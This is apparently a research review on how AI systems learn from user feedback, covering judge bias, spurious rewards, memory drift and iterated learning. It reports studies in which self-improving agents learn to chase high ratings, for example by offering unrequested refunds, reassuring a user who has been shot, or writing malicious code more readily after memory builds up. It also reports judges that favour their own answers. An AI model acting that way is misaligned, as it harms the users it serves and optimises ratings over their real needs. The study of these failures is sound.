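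For real complaints, people and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed only weakly on the labels (kappa of 0.24 on 63 revisions), so all the figures for real complaints are uncertain. Gemini may have credited some revisions because they appeared to respond to the complaint, in which case the judge was right to reject them and the 34% figure could be far off. The 54.6% for inserted errors is more trustworthy, and it is a poor result for a task where the right choice is always the same. Nobody checked the judge's choices between revisions by hand, because the annotators found long answers on unfamiliar subjects too hard to compare.

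The study is also about errors rather than personal preferences. Before the experiment with real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash removed about half of them because they would not apply to everyone asking the same question, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. This filter makes sense for a developer who wants better answers for everyone, but it excludes the kind of preference that lessons often describe. A judge with more factual knowledge can recognise a factual correction, but that knowledge does not show whether a particular person likes short answers.

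The team also tested something close to a thumbs-down by shortening the complaints about 400 of the inserted errors to remarks such as "Wrong" or "Nope". These remarks raised the share of errors fixed by about 3 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 points for Qwen3-8B, compared with 9 and 32 points for the full complaints. For answers with cause and effect reversed, they reduced Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. A model told only that something is wrong has to guess what, so most of the revision comes from the model. None of these experiments tested a thumbs-up, which gives the model no error to look for.

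### What a grading interpreter throws away

Many systems that learn from feedback use a model both to write a better answer and to judge whether it is better. If the judge cannot see the user's complaint, it can reject the better answer. Suppose a developer makes preference pairs from the 1,000 real complaints by letting the judge choose between Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions. In 215 cases, only the informed revision solved the user's problem. At the reported rates, the judge would choose that revision in about 73 of those cases, reject it in about 135, and call a tie in the other 7. So in most of the cases where only the user knew what was wrong, the developer would be training the model to repeat the mistake, with data that looks as if it came from user feedback. These numbers are approximate because the labels are weak.

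This gives a second way to interpret Jin and colleagues' finding that training worked much better after a reward model filtered the revisions. The filter may have removed good corrections that the reward model couldn't recognise, as well as noise. Higher scores on tests graded by other models would not reveal that loss.

Showing the grader the complaint should help. It raised the success rate of informed answers from 19% to 48% in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that many revisions had fixed the problem when it could read the complaint. But a grader told what the user wanted may reward any answer that appears to comply, even when the user was mistaken. A bare thumbs-down would give the grader almost no information about which revision to choose.

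### Do judges prefer their own answers?

When a judge lacks information about what the user wanted, its choice depends on its own standards. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) recounts findings that judges favour answers for their length, sentiment or position on the page. Judges also tend to favour answers they wrote, a bias called self-preference. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found it in models judging news summaries and linked it to the models' ability to recognise their own writing. Self-preference would matter here because the interpreter often writes the new answer, and the same model may then grade it.

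A judge may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Later studies therefore used questions with known answers and counted only cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, and may choose between answers to it almost at random. About half of those choices would then look like self-preference.

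Their solution was to replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Let *s*(*a*, *r*) be the probability that the judge prefers answer *a* to a better reference answer *r*. Self-preference is then

Δ = *s*(judge's own wrong answer, *r*) − *s*(another model's wrong answer, *r*).

On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance of winning on average, 20 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, so some of its apparent self-preference was real. Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 32.9% chance, nearly 5 points less than it gave other models', so its apparent self-preference was only poor judgement.

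Across 37,448 comparisons from repeats of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. About half the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect. In the repeat of the news summary experiment, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' weaker summaries. The repeat relied on GPT-5 to judge which summaries were weaker, so it is not conclusive, but the 2024 result now looks much less certain.

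The remaining self-preference was sometimes large. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. On questions about common misconceptions, three smaller models did so by 9 to 12 points. Larger models generally showed more self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues also found that asking judges to reason before choosing didn't reliably reduce it.

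A newer paper, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how outside judges rank the same answer, so the answer's quality cannot explain the difference. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even after the analysis accounted for the order of the answers and for judges that score generously. Removing the marking criteria did not weaken the effect. Telling judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the models' names offers little protection.

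The medical result is compatible with the weaker findings of Roytburg and colleagues because the tests measure different things. A judge that is wrong about a drug will overrate any answer containing the same mistake, including its own. This counts as self-preference in the medical test, but comparing the judge's answers with other models' wrong answers removes much of it. The two kinds of bias do similar damage when a model learns from users. When a user correctly points out a mistake, the judge marks the correction down because it conflicts with what the model has already learned.

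Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model has different biases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them. It cites other work linking self-preference to how predictable the text is to the judge. If that link holds, an answer shaped by an unusual request would be at a disadvantage with many judges, whoever wrote it.

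### The reasons models give for people's choices

An interpreter, unlike a judge that compares answers, has to explain why somebody liked one. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compares models' choices and explanations with those of real people. The human data came from 29 studies that organisations had run to choose between designs for websites, apps and notifications. The studies included 78 choices and 2,073 participants, many of whom had explained their choice. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 the same pictures and questions and told them to answer as the participants would.

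GPT-4.1 picked the most popular design in 53% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 did so in 65%. Most tasks offered only a few options, so guessing would often have been right too. The 12-point difference may be real, but 78 tasks are too few to tell. Describing the participants in detail, including their ages, education and personalities, made almost no difference.

When GPT-4.1 answered for a whole group at once, it spread its choices more evenly than people did. But when it played one participant at a time, most of the simulated participants chose the same design. Their choices differed significantly from those of real people in 91% of tasks, compared with 44% for simulated groups. Interpreting feedback is closer to playing one participant, since an interpreter usually reads one person's conversation at a time. If it behaves similarly, the lessons it draws from thousands of conversations would be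 much more alike than the users' actual wishes.

The models' explanations resemble the lesson about concise answers with runnable code. They praised general qualities such as clarity, and in one case the visibility of buttons that were identical in every option. People more often mentioned a specific difference between the designs, or how a design made them feel. Some people disliked every option, a response the models never gave. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the models' explanations scored about 0.70 when compared with people's and about 0.90 when compared with those from other versions of the simulation. Even when a model picked the same design as the participants, it gave different reasons.

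That last result matters most for interpreting clicks, because an interpreter is given the user's click and has to supply only the reason. The comparison is inexact, though, because the participants judged pictures rather than written answers. The researchers also work with UXtweak, the company whose platform hosted the studies, which has an interest in organisations continuing to test designs on people. Newer models might do better. Still, a model's plausible explanation is weak evidence of a user's actual reason, even when the model predicts the user's choice correctly.

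Models can do better if they are allowed to ask questions. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, gave each simulated user up to three hidden preferences and had assistants find them by asking questions in at most ten exchanges. An assistant succeeded if its answer satisfied every preference. Success rates in these tests and in a guessing game ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the subject and the number of hidden facts. More preferences generally made the task harder.

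In one conversation, a user who avoided spicy food wanted restaurant recommendations in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regional dishes and festivals, and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. The assistants were small models from 2024, and the simulated users always answered truthfully, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models or real people. But even these assistants could ask the user questions, which is a large advantage over an interpreter that reads the log after the user has left.

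### Better scores from random rewards

An improvement in the model after training on the lessons would not show that they reflect users' wishes, because a model can improve even when its rewards contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and rewarded its answers at random, each with a 50% chance. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose from 49.4% by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, and rewarding only answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points.

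The gains depended on the model. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. They also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after the model's training data ended. The rewards that did not depend on correct answers changed its score there by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to a habit Qwen already had. Before the experiment, Qwen wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 35% or less for answers in words alone. After training with random rewards, it used code in more than 90% of its answers. Making Qwen begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" was enough to raise its score by 15 points. The same instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points, so strengthening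 a habit helps only if the habit leads to correct answers.

It is less clear how random rewards could strengthen a habit. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With random rewards, this should push in no particular direction. However, GRPO also uses clipping, which stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.50 can rise to 0.60 in one update, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Common behaviour can therefore increase more than rare behaviour. When the team removed clipping, the steady improvement disappeared. The original version of the paper by Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open, but the 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation.

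Other researchers disagree. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises the evidence. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On a fresh test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also points to memorised answers and looks for the mechanism in Qwen that retrieves them.

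Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that clipping has too small an effect to teach a model anything directly, though it makes answers less varied. They also found that random rewards improved Llama models, and contamination of Qwen cannot explain those gains. They argue that a strong model gives few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce by accident, so the training does less damage and is more likely to help.

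In a more controlled experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* trains two saved versions of one OLMo model, from just before and just after a change in its training data, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When both were trained on answers written by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models themselves. The problems were newly generated, so the models could not have memorised them.

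In another test, the researchers replaced each problem with random text but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. Neither the rewards nor the questions contained any mathematics to learn, so training must have brought out an ability the model already had.

*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled, since the studies used different models, prompts and training settings. Several causes may well contribute, all involving something the model had before it received any rewards, such as a useful habit, a memorised answer or an unused ability.

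These experiments rewarded answers to mathematics problems, and nobody has shown that lessons from user feedback produce the same effect. The risk is still plausible because an interpreter's lessons are far from random. They describe clear, concise and well-organised answers, which a capable model can already write and other models tend to reward. Training on them could improve test scores even if every thumbs-up had been matched to the wrong conversation. To find out whether the users' feedback contributed anything, a developer would have to train a second model on lessons written from shuffled reactions and check whether it improves as much.

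## How do stored lessons drift from what users meant?

Interpretive drift can begin without retraining, although retraining can add to it. A system first infers a lesson from a user's reaction, then broadens it to cover more people or situations, and later rewrites it to save space or merge it with other notes. Each step can add an error, and the later steps usually start from the stored lesson rather than the user's reaction.

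### Drawing the wrong lesson

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested what AI agents infer from records of which actions earned good ratings. The paper defines *misevolution* as unintended and harmful change in an agent that improves itself. In one example, a customer service agent whose past refunds received high ratings starts offering refunds to customers who never asked for one.

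Their main experiment had 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent received records of six past interactions, three successful and three not. The customer service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 and listed each action's past success rate. The agent then had to answer a new request, such as a question about the exchange policy. Seven models took the agent's role, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human judge checked the replies.

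In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose actions that had scored well but harmed the user or the business. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and it offered reassurance and suggested breathing deeply. Without the records, none of the seven models made a bad choice in any case, so the records caused the problem.

The researchers wrote these histories by hand to control what the agent saw. The 60% figure therefore measures how readily models follow a misleading history, not how often real feedback produces one. The prompt also encouraged the mistake by defining success as a high rating. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on the same benchmark, and they resisted the misleading records 54–73% of the time before any further training. Larger models don't seem to be safer here, though the two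 teams may have scored the replies differently.

Shao, Ren and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the agent built up its own history over 100 rounds. Qwen2.5-72B played both the agent and the customers, who were told to describe a problem or ask about a policy, but never to request a refund. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that, shortly before, the agent had given a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. After that, it associated refunds with high ratings.

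This suggests that a single rated interaction can teach a bad lesson, but the evidence is thin. The simulation covered one scenario with one older model. The rating prompt printed with it also describes a different situation, in which a customer gives high marks only to a sales representative who lies about a drone. It is therefore unclear how the simulated customers rated refunds.

The agent was right that refunds went with high ratings in its records, but it mistakenly treated a high rating as the goal. An interpreter could make the same mistake if it noticed that answers opening with a compliment, like the Python one, got more thumbs-ups.

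Telling the models to treat the records only as references and to decide for themselves reduced the average rate of bad choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. The team also found that a coding agent refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code before it accumulated memory from ordinary programming tasks, but 54.4% afterwards.

### Turning one wish into a rule for everybody

The lesson from the Python click, "users prefer concise answers with runnable code", generalizes one person's reaction to all users. Written feedback carries the same risk, since a model judged that only about half of the real complaints in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study would apply to everyone.

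Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, designed a system called SLIFT to limit how far each piece of feedback spreads. A model splits the user's message into separate points and gives each a label:

- *Fix*: something that every acceptable answer to the original request needs, such as a corrected fact
- *Spec*: an optional refinement, such as an analogy from the kitchen
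- *Null*: anything that gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, such as an unrelated request for a poem

More precisely, let *V*(*x*) be the set of answers that fully satisfy request *x*, and *V*(*x*; *c*) the subset that also satisfies point *c*. The point is a Fix if the two sets are the same, and a Spec if the second is smaller but not empty. Suppose the Python user had replied, "it crashes on names with spaces, and just the code, please". The first point is a Fix because a script that crashes on ordinary file names doesn't fully satisfy the request. The second is a Spec because an answer with some explanation still could.

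SLIFT then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the same frozen model. The first, the Generalist, learns new default behaviour from the Fix points. SLIFT trains it with the hindsight comparison developed by Kleine Buening and colleagues, but gives the model in hindsight only the Fix points instead of the whole message. An extra term in the loss discourages other changes.

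The second adapter, the Specialist, learns when optional refinements are worth making. It reads the request and the Generalist's draft and outputs either KEEP, or APPLY with a note on what to change. If it outputs APPLY, the Generalist revises the draft once.

In a sample of 15,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null, and Ministral 3 14B produced almost the same split. If these labels are roughly right, a system that turned every point into a default rule would be wrong about four times in five.

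Li, Pan and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the system. These are the results for Ministral 3 14B. For MemoryBench, the feedback came from simulated users. For the other two benchmarks, the model had trained on real conversations.

| Version | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.8 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Full SLIFT | 53.2 | 69.7 | 66.4 |
| Spec points trained into default behaviour | 51.1 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
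| Spec points discarded | 51.4 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Specialist trained without KEEP examples | 50.9 | 57.6 | 64.1 |

Training optional wishes into the model's default behaviour worked about as well as discarding them, so a system that turns such wishes into defaults may gain nothing from collecting them. Removing the KEEP examples did more damage, lowering the score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, by 12 points to well below the original model's. The researchers attribute the drop to the Specialist never learning to leave a draft alone, which leads it to make unnecessary changes and break instructions the draft had already followed.

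SLIFT's benefits were much smaller on new requests from real users. The two adapters together raised its win rate there by only about one percentage point, and the Specialist changed 2% of the answers. Real feedback is also harder to use. A model judged the feedback fully usable for 97% of the MemoryBench tasks and 50% of those from real conversations.

SLIFT also leaves the decision about scope to a model. If that model treats brevity as part of any good answer to a coding question, it may label "just the code, please" a Fix and make brevity the default. The Specialist receives the request and the draft but not a profile of the user, so it cannot tell a programmer from a student when both word a question the same way. A bare thumbs-up contains no text to split, so SLIFT would learn nothing from the Python click, which is reasonable.

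### Preferences in the wrong situation

Keeping a separate memory for each user prevents the system from applying one person's preference to everyone, but the system can still apply that preference in the wrong situation. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for this error, which it calls "memory scope overgeneralization". Its grading instructions require an answer to follow a remembered preference only where that preference still fits the task, the audience and the other people involved.

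A model can recognise when a preference applies and still apply it too broadly. *PairPref* (2026) used 1,227 pairs of situations to test when a preference that is still valid should guide an answer. Models often picked the appropriate reply from a set of options, but when they wrote their own, they often applied the preference in both situations. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) likewise found that assistants carried preferences about how they should interact from one context into another where they didn't belong, whichever memory system the assistants used.

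Users seem to notice when an assistant relies too heavily on what it has stored. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users preferred answers written with memory in 43.3% of comparisons when the prompt called for cautious use of memory. When the prompt encouraged aggressive use, this fell to 34.6%, and users preferred the answer written without memory in 49.3%. Which answer users preferred varied between models, so how a model uses memory may be more of a problem than memory itself.

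In the Python case, the stored lesson might now read "give concise answers with runnable code". It no longer mentions the question that prompted it, so the assistant could apply the lesson to someone who wants to understand how a program works.

### Rewriting towards the model's habits

As a memory fills up, a model may condense it, as Anthropic's dreaming feature does. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) studied how repeated rewriting changes ordinary texts. They gave a model a human-written text, gave its output to a fresh copy of the model, and continued for 50 steps. They ran 1,800 of these chains, using 20 starting texts, six models and three instructions, with five repeats of each combination.

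They measured how rude, positive, difficult and long the texts were, then fitted a line to predict each final value from the starting one:

final value = *I* + *s* × starting value.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, running further chains on the results brings the value closer and closer to *I*/(1 − *s*), wherever it started. Perez and colleagues call this point an attractor. In an invented example where *I* is 800 characters and *s* is 0.2, the attractor is 1,000 characters. One chain would turn a text of 3,000 characters into one of 1,400, and a text of 200 characters into one of 840, reducing the difference in length from 2,800 characters to 560.

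The fitted lines implied an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Rudeness fell almost to zero within a few steps. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them. If a memory behaves the same way, its notes will come to reflect the model that maintains them. An angry complaint might also become polite, which would hide how much the problem mattered to the user.

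The pull was strongest when the models had to continue a text and weakest when they had to rephrase it without changing its meaning. Rephrasing is most like carefully maintaining a memory, so the stronger results probably overstate the risk. But merging and summarising notes give a model more freedom than rephrasing does.

Newer models still lose information when they edit a document repeatedly. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models pairs of instructions in which the second should undo the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and then merging them back into one. After 20 edits, the documents' similarity scores against the originals were 81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 72% for GPT-5.4.

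These losses average only 1–1.7% per edit, so a developer checking one update could easily miss them. Early scores also may not predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but 48% and 64%, respectively, after 20. The documents were several thousand tokens long and the edits were complicated, so a short note about a user should degrade less. But a short note also has little redundancy, so changing one word can reverse its meaning.

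### Context collapse and itemised notes

Sometimes a model loses most of its notes in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports a case in Dynamic Cheatsheet, a memory system in which a model rewrites all its notes after each task. In a test on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated apps such as email, the notes were 18,282 tokens long at step 60 and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

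The researchers call this *context collapse*. They describe only one case in detail, but argue that it can happen whenever a model rewrites its entire memory. They also describe a slower problem, *brevity bias*, in which repeated editing favours short, general instructions. In an earlier study of software testing, different runs kept producing near-copies of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected", an instruction that leaves out everything specific to the program.

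Their solution, called ACE, stores the notes as separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. After a task, one model call extracts lessons, and another turns them into a few proposed additions. Ordinary code then merges these into the list, so no model has to rewrite the whole memory. A separate step removes near-duplicates. When agents updated their notes as they worked, ACE averaged 59.5% on AppWorld, compared with 51.9% for Dynamic Cheatsheet and 42.4% for the same model without notes.

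Itemised editing protects a lesson from accidental deletion but does not make it true. ACE worked well on AppWorld without correct answers because the agent could see whether its code ran. On a financial labelling task without such a signal, ACE's notes lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. When ACE received correct answers, its notes raised accuracy to 76.7%. Users' clicks seem closer to the financial task without correct answers, since a thumbs-up does not show whether the interpreter explained it correctly.

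### Keeping the original evidence

Repeatedly rewriting lessons can make them worse even when the evidence behind them is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write notes from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without notes. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the notes in one pass over all the puzzles, but when it updated them after every puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to 53% by the tenth round.

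In another experiment, they limited how GPT-5.4 could update its notes, while keeping the puzzles and their order the same:

| How the model handled its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Could rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Could only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Could add or delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Could only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Kept the raw records and wrote no notes | 76.6% |

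Even the best way of writing notes did worse than keeping the raw records, so the model lost some information the first time it summarised them. Hiding the old notes raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, which suggests that existing notes distorted how the model summarised new evidence. An interpreter that reads its earlier lessons about a user before a new reaction could similarly interpret the reaction to fit those lessons.

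Notes also lost the conditions under which they applied. In a simulated household, one task required an agent to put an object somewhere, and a similar task required it to clean the object first. Lessons from one task misled it on the other. Across a series of 15 science tasks, a shared memory accumulated overgeneral notes about five times as fast as separate memories for each task.

ACE had these problems too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested seven memory systems, including ACE, and each declined from its best performance in at least one setting. ACE's notes could still help on household tasks, where they raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 54% to 79% even though ACE wasn't given the correct answers, but giving the model raw records raised it to as much as 92%. Stronger agents that managed their own memories also declined over time. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%,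 then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above where it started.

All of these tasks had right answers, and none of the experiments measured whether notes about people continued to match what those people wanted. The results still support keeping each lesson attached to the reaction and conversation it came from, so that a later model could return to the evidence instead of summarising a summary. If a user gave only a thumbs-up, the record would at least show how little they had expressed. The researchers acknowledge that raw records keep growing, so a system cannot rely on them alone forever.

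Without that record, nothing would stop the Python lesson from changing again. A model tidying the memory might merge "give concise answers with runnable code" with another user's complaint about long introductions, and write "give the code and skip the explanation". If the original user asks months later why a script overwrote half their photos, the assistant would reply with only a corrected script, because the memory lists that rule as user feedback. The user only clicked thumbs-up on a short answer and would not recognise the rule as something they had asked for.

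## Does repeating the process return the model's own assumptions?

When Perez and colleagues had models repeatedly rewrite texts, the texts moved towards an end point that depended on the model and its instructions. A theory from research on how languages evolve predicts that, under certain conditions, such chains settle on the learners' own prior and retain nothing of the original message.

The theory is about iterated learning, in which each learner learns from data that an earlier learner produced. The first learner infers a hypothesis about what produced its data, then uses that hypothesis to produce new data. The second learner sees only the new data and does the same for the third. Children learn language from their parents in roughly this way. In a feedback pipeline, the hypothesis is a belief about what users want, and the data are the answers, lessons or notes that the next model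 learns from.

### Why a chain settles on the prior

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens if all learners apply Bayes' rule and share the same prior. They first considered learners who sample, meaning that a learner who thinks there is a 70% chance that users want brevity adopts that hypothesis 70% of the time and the alternative 30%.

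Let *P*(*h*) be the prior probability of hypothesis *h*, and *P*(*d* | *h*) the probability that a learner who holds *h* produces data *d*. Suppose the chain has reached a point where each hypothesis is exactly as likely as its prior. The probability that the next learner adopts hypothesis *i* is then

Σⱼ Σ_d *P*(*i* | *d*) *P*(*d* | *j*) *P*(*j*) = Σ_d *P*(*i* | *d*) *P*(*d*) = Σ_d *P*(*d* | *i*) *P*(*i*) = *P*(*i*).

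The first step sums over the hypotheses *j* that the previous learner might have held, which gives the overall probability of the data. The second step uses Bayes' rule. The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data sum to one. So a chain that reaches the prior stays there.

The chain will also approach the prior from any starting point, by a standard theorem about Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. The theorem requires that learners can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other and that the chain doesn't cycle between them in a fixed pattern. The first condition would fail if each hypothesis produced data that no other could, because every learner would then copy the previous one perfectly and the original hypothesis would last forever.

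The prior influences every step of the chain, while the original data influence only the first. Giving each learner more data slows the loss of the original data's influence but doesn't change where the chain ends up. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) confirmed the prediction in an experiment where people passed a relationship between two quantities from one person to the next. The chains converged on the relationship that people find easiest to learn.

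### A chain with two hypotheses

Suppose users want either brevity or detail, and every model in the chain starts with a prior of 0.7 for brevity and 0.3 for detail. Each model passes one piece of data to the next, such as a short or long example answer, and that piece matches the model's own hypothesis 60% of the time.

A model that receives a short example raises its probability for brevity to 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or 0.78. A model that receives a long one lowers it to 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18), or 0.61. If the first model is certain that users want detail, it produces a short example 40% of the time and a long one 60% of the time. The chance that the second model adopts brevity is therefore

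0.4 × 0.78 + 0.6 × 0.61 ≈ 0.68.

After another step the chance of brevity is 0.699, and it settles at 0.70. The first model's certainty has almost no effect after a single handover. If each model passes on ten examples instead of one, the chance is about 0.50 after one step, 0.65 after two and 0.68 after three, but it still settles at 0.70.

Learners that sample a hypothesis reproduce the prior, but learners that always pick the most likely one can greatly exaggerate it. Here, brevity has a prior probability of 0.7 and is still more likely than detail after a long example, at 0.61, so every model after the first picks it. With ten examples per step, a model picks detail only if at least seven are long, and over many steps about 92% of models pick brevity.

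Griffiths and Kalish found that a slight preference can have as much effect as a strong one. In their two-language case, some data fit both hypotheses equally well, just as a thumbs-up on a short answer full of working code could mean that the user likes short answers or likes working code. A learner who picks the most probable hypothesis will choose the one it already favoured whenever it sees such data. By their formula, if half the data are uninformative and 5% of the rest are errors, the chain spends about 95% of its time on the favoured hypothesis, whether that hypothesis had a prior probability of 0.51 or 0.94.

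An interpreter that writes down only its best explanation for each reaction is more like these learners than the ones who sample. Recording several explanations with their probabilities and passing them all on would bring it closer to sampling.

### Adding real users

So far the models have seen no user reactions. Suppose now that real users want detail, and that each model also sees some of their reactions. Each reaction matches what users want 60% of the time. Each model still passes one example to the next and still samples.

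| Fresh reactions in each round | Where the probability of brevity settles |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| One | 0.68 |
| 20, split 12 to 8 for detail | 0.32 |
| 100, split 60 to 40 for detail | below 0.001 |

A single weak reaction per round barely helps, because it points the wrong way 40% of the time and the next model starts again from the same prior. Suppose instead that each round has 20 reactions, 12 for detail and 8 for brevity. Each extra reaction for detail multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a lead of four multiplies them by about 5.1. This lowers the probability of brevity from 0.7 to 0.32. If every round brings the same split, the prior and the reactions together act like a new prior, and the chain settles there.

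The outcome depends on how much user feedback each round includes, and a developer can include more by keeping old reactions. Twenty reactions that arrive one at a time, each discarded after use, leave brevity at 0.68. If the developer stores them and gives each new model the whole collection, the twentieth model receives all 20. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove a related result for chains without outside evidence. Training each learner slightly longer than the last is enough to preserve what the first learner taught.

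More reactions help only if the interpreter reads them correctly. Suppose it misreads one in five reactions favoring detail as favoring brevity. If the reactions actually favor detail 60 to 40, they are recorded as favoring brevity 52 to 48, and the chain settles at 0.92. Collecting more reactions would then make the models more confident in the wrong answer.

### Do language models behave this way?

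Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran chains of prompts with GPT-4 without changing its weights. In one task, they told GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. A program then drew a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan to use in the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task.

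The answers settled within 1 to 11 rounds, depending on the task, and mostly resembled the priors that earlier studies had found in people. This comparison was visual because the human data were available only as graphs. A further test used the priors recovered for questions about cause and effect to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. On three of four measures, they predicted those answers better than a prior that treated all possibilities as equally likely, mostly by small margins.

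Zhu and Griffiths' coin-flip result has another explanation. Their chains ended with coins that nearly always landed heads or nearly always landed tails, as if GPT-4 expected most coins to be rigged. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) points out that a model with no prior would produce the same pattern. Suppose the model is told that 7 of 10 flips were heads and predicts 70 heads in 100 flips. The program then simulates ten flips with a 70% chance of heads. If 8 are heads, the model next predicts 80. The prediction moves up and down by chance until all ten flips land the same way, and then it stays at 0 or 100.

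Cui and Yu therefore started chains from different points. If a chain reveals a prior, it should end in the same place wherever it starts. On coins, GPT-4o mini failed this test because its end points varied with the starting values. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B passed, and the two Claude models settled around fair coins. On life expectancy, all six models tested passed. So some models do return to their own assumptions on some questions, but an extreme result does not prove an extreme assumption. A feedback pipeline that faithfully copied the balance of a few reactions in each round could also end up giving only short answers, purely by chance.

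### Steering a chain towards a known bias

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024), Ren, Guo and colleagues extended the theory to chains with a filter between rounds, such as a judge that discards bad examples. They argue that learners who pick the most likely hypothesis will all converge on a single one, at a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass the filter. This is a stronger result than Griffiths and Kalish's, whose learners kept switching hypotheses when the data were informative enough, as with the 92% in the example above.

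Ren and colleagues tested the idea on puzzles in which a model works out which of five objects turn on a light. In each round, a model inferred a rule from examples and wrote new examples for a fresh copy to learn from. To plant a bias, the researchers named one object "screen" and added a line to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. Over the rounds, the models became increasingly likely to conclude that the screen did not turn on the light. The bias grew faster when the hint was stronger and when the starting examples gave less evidence about the rule.

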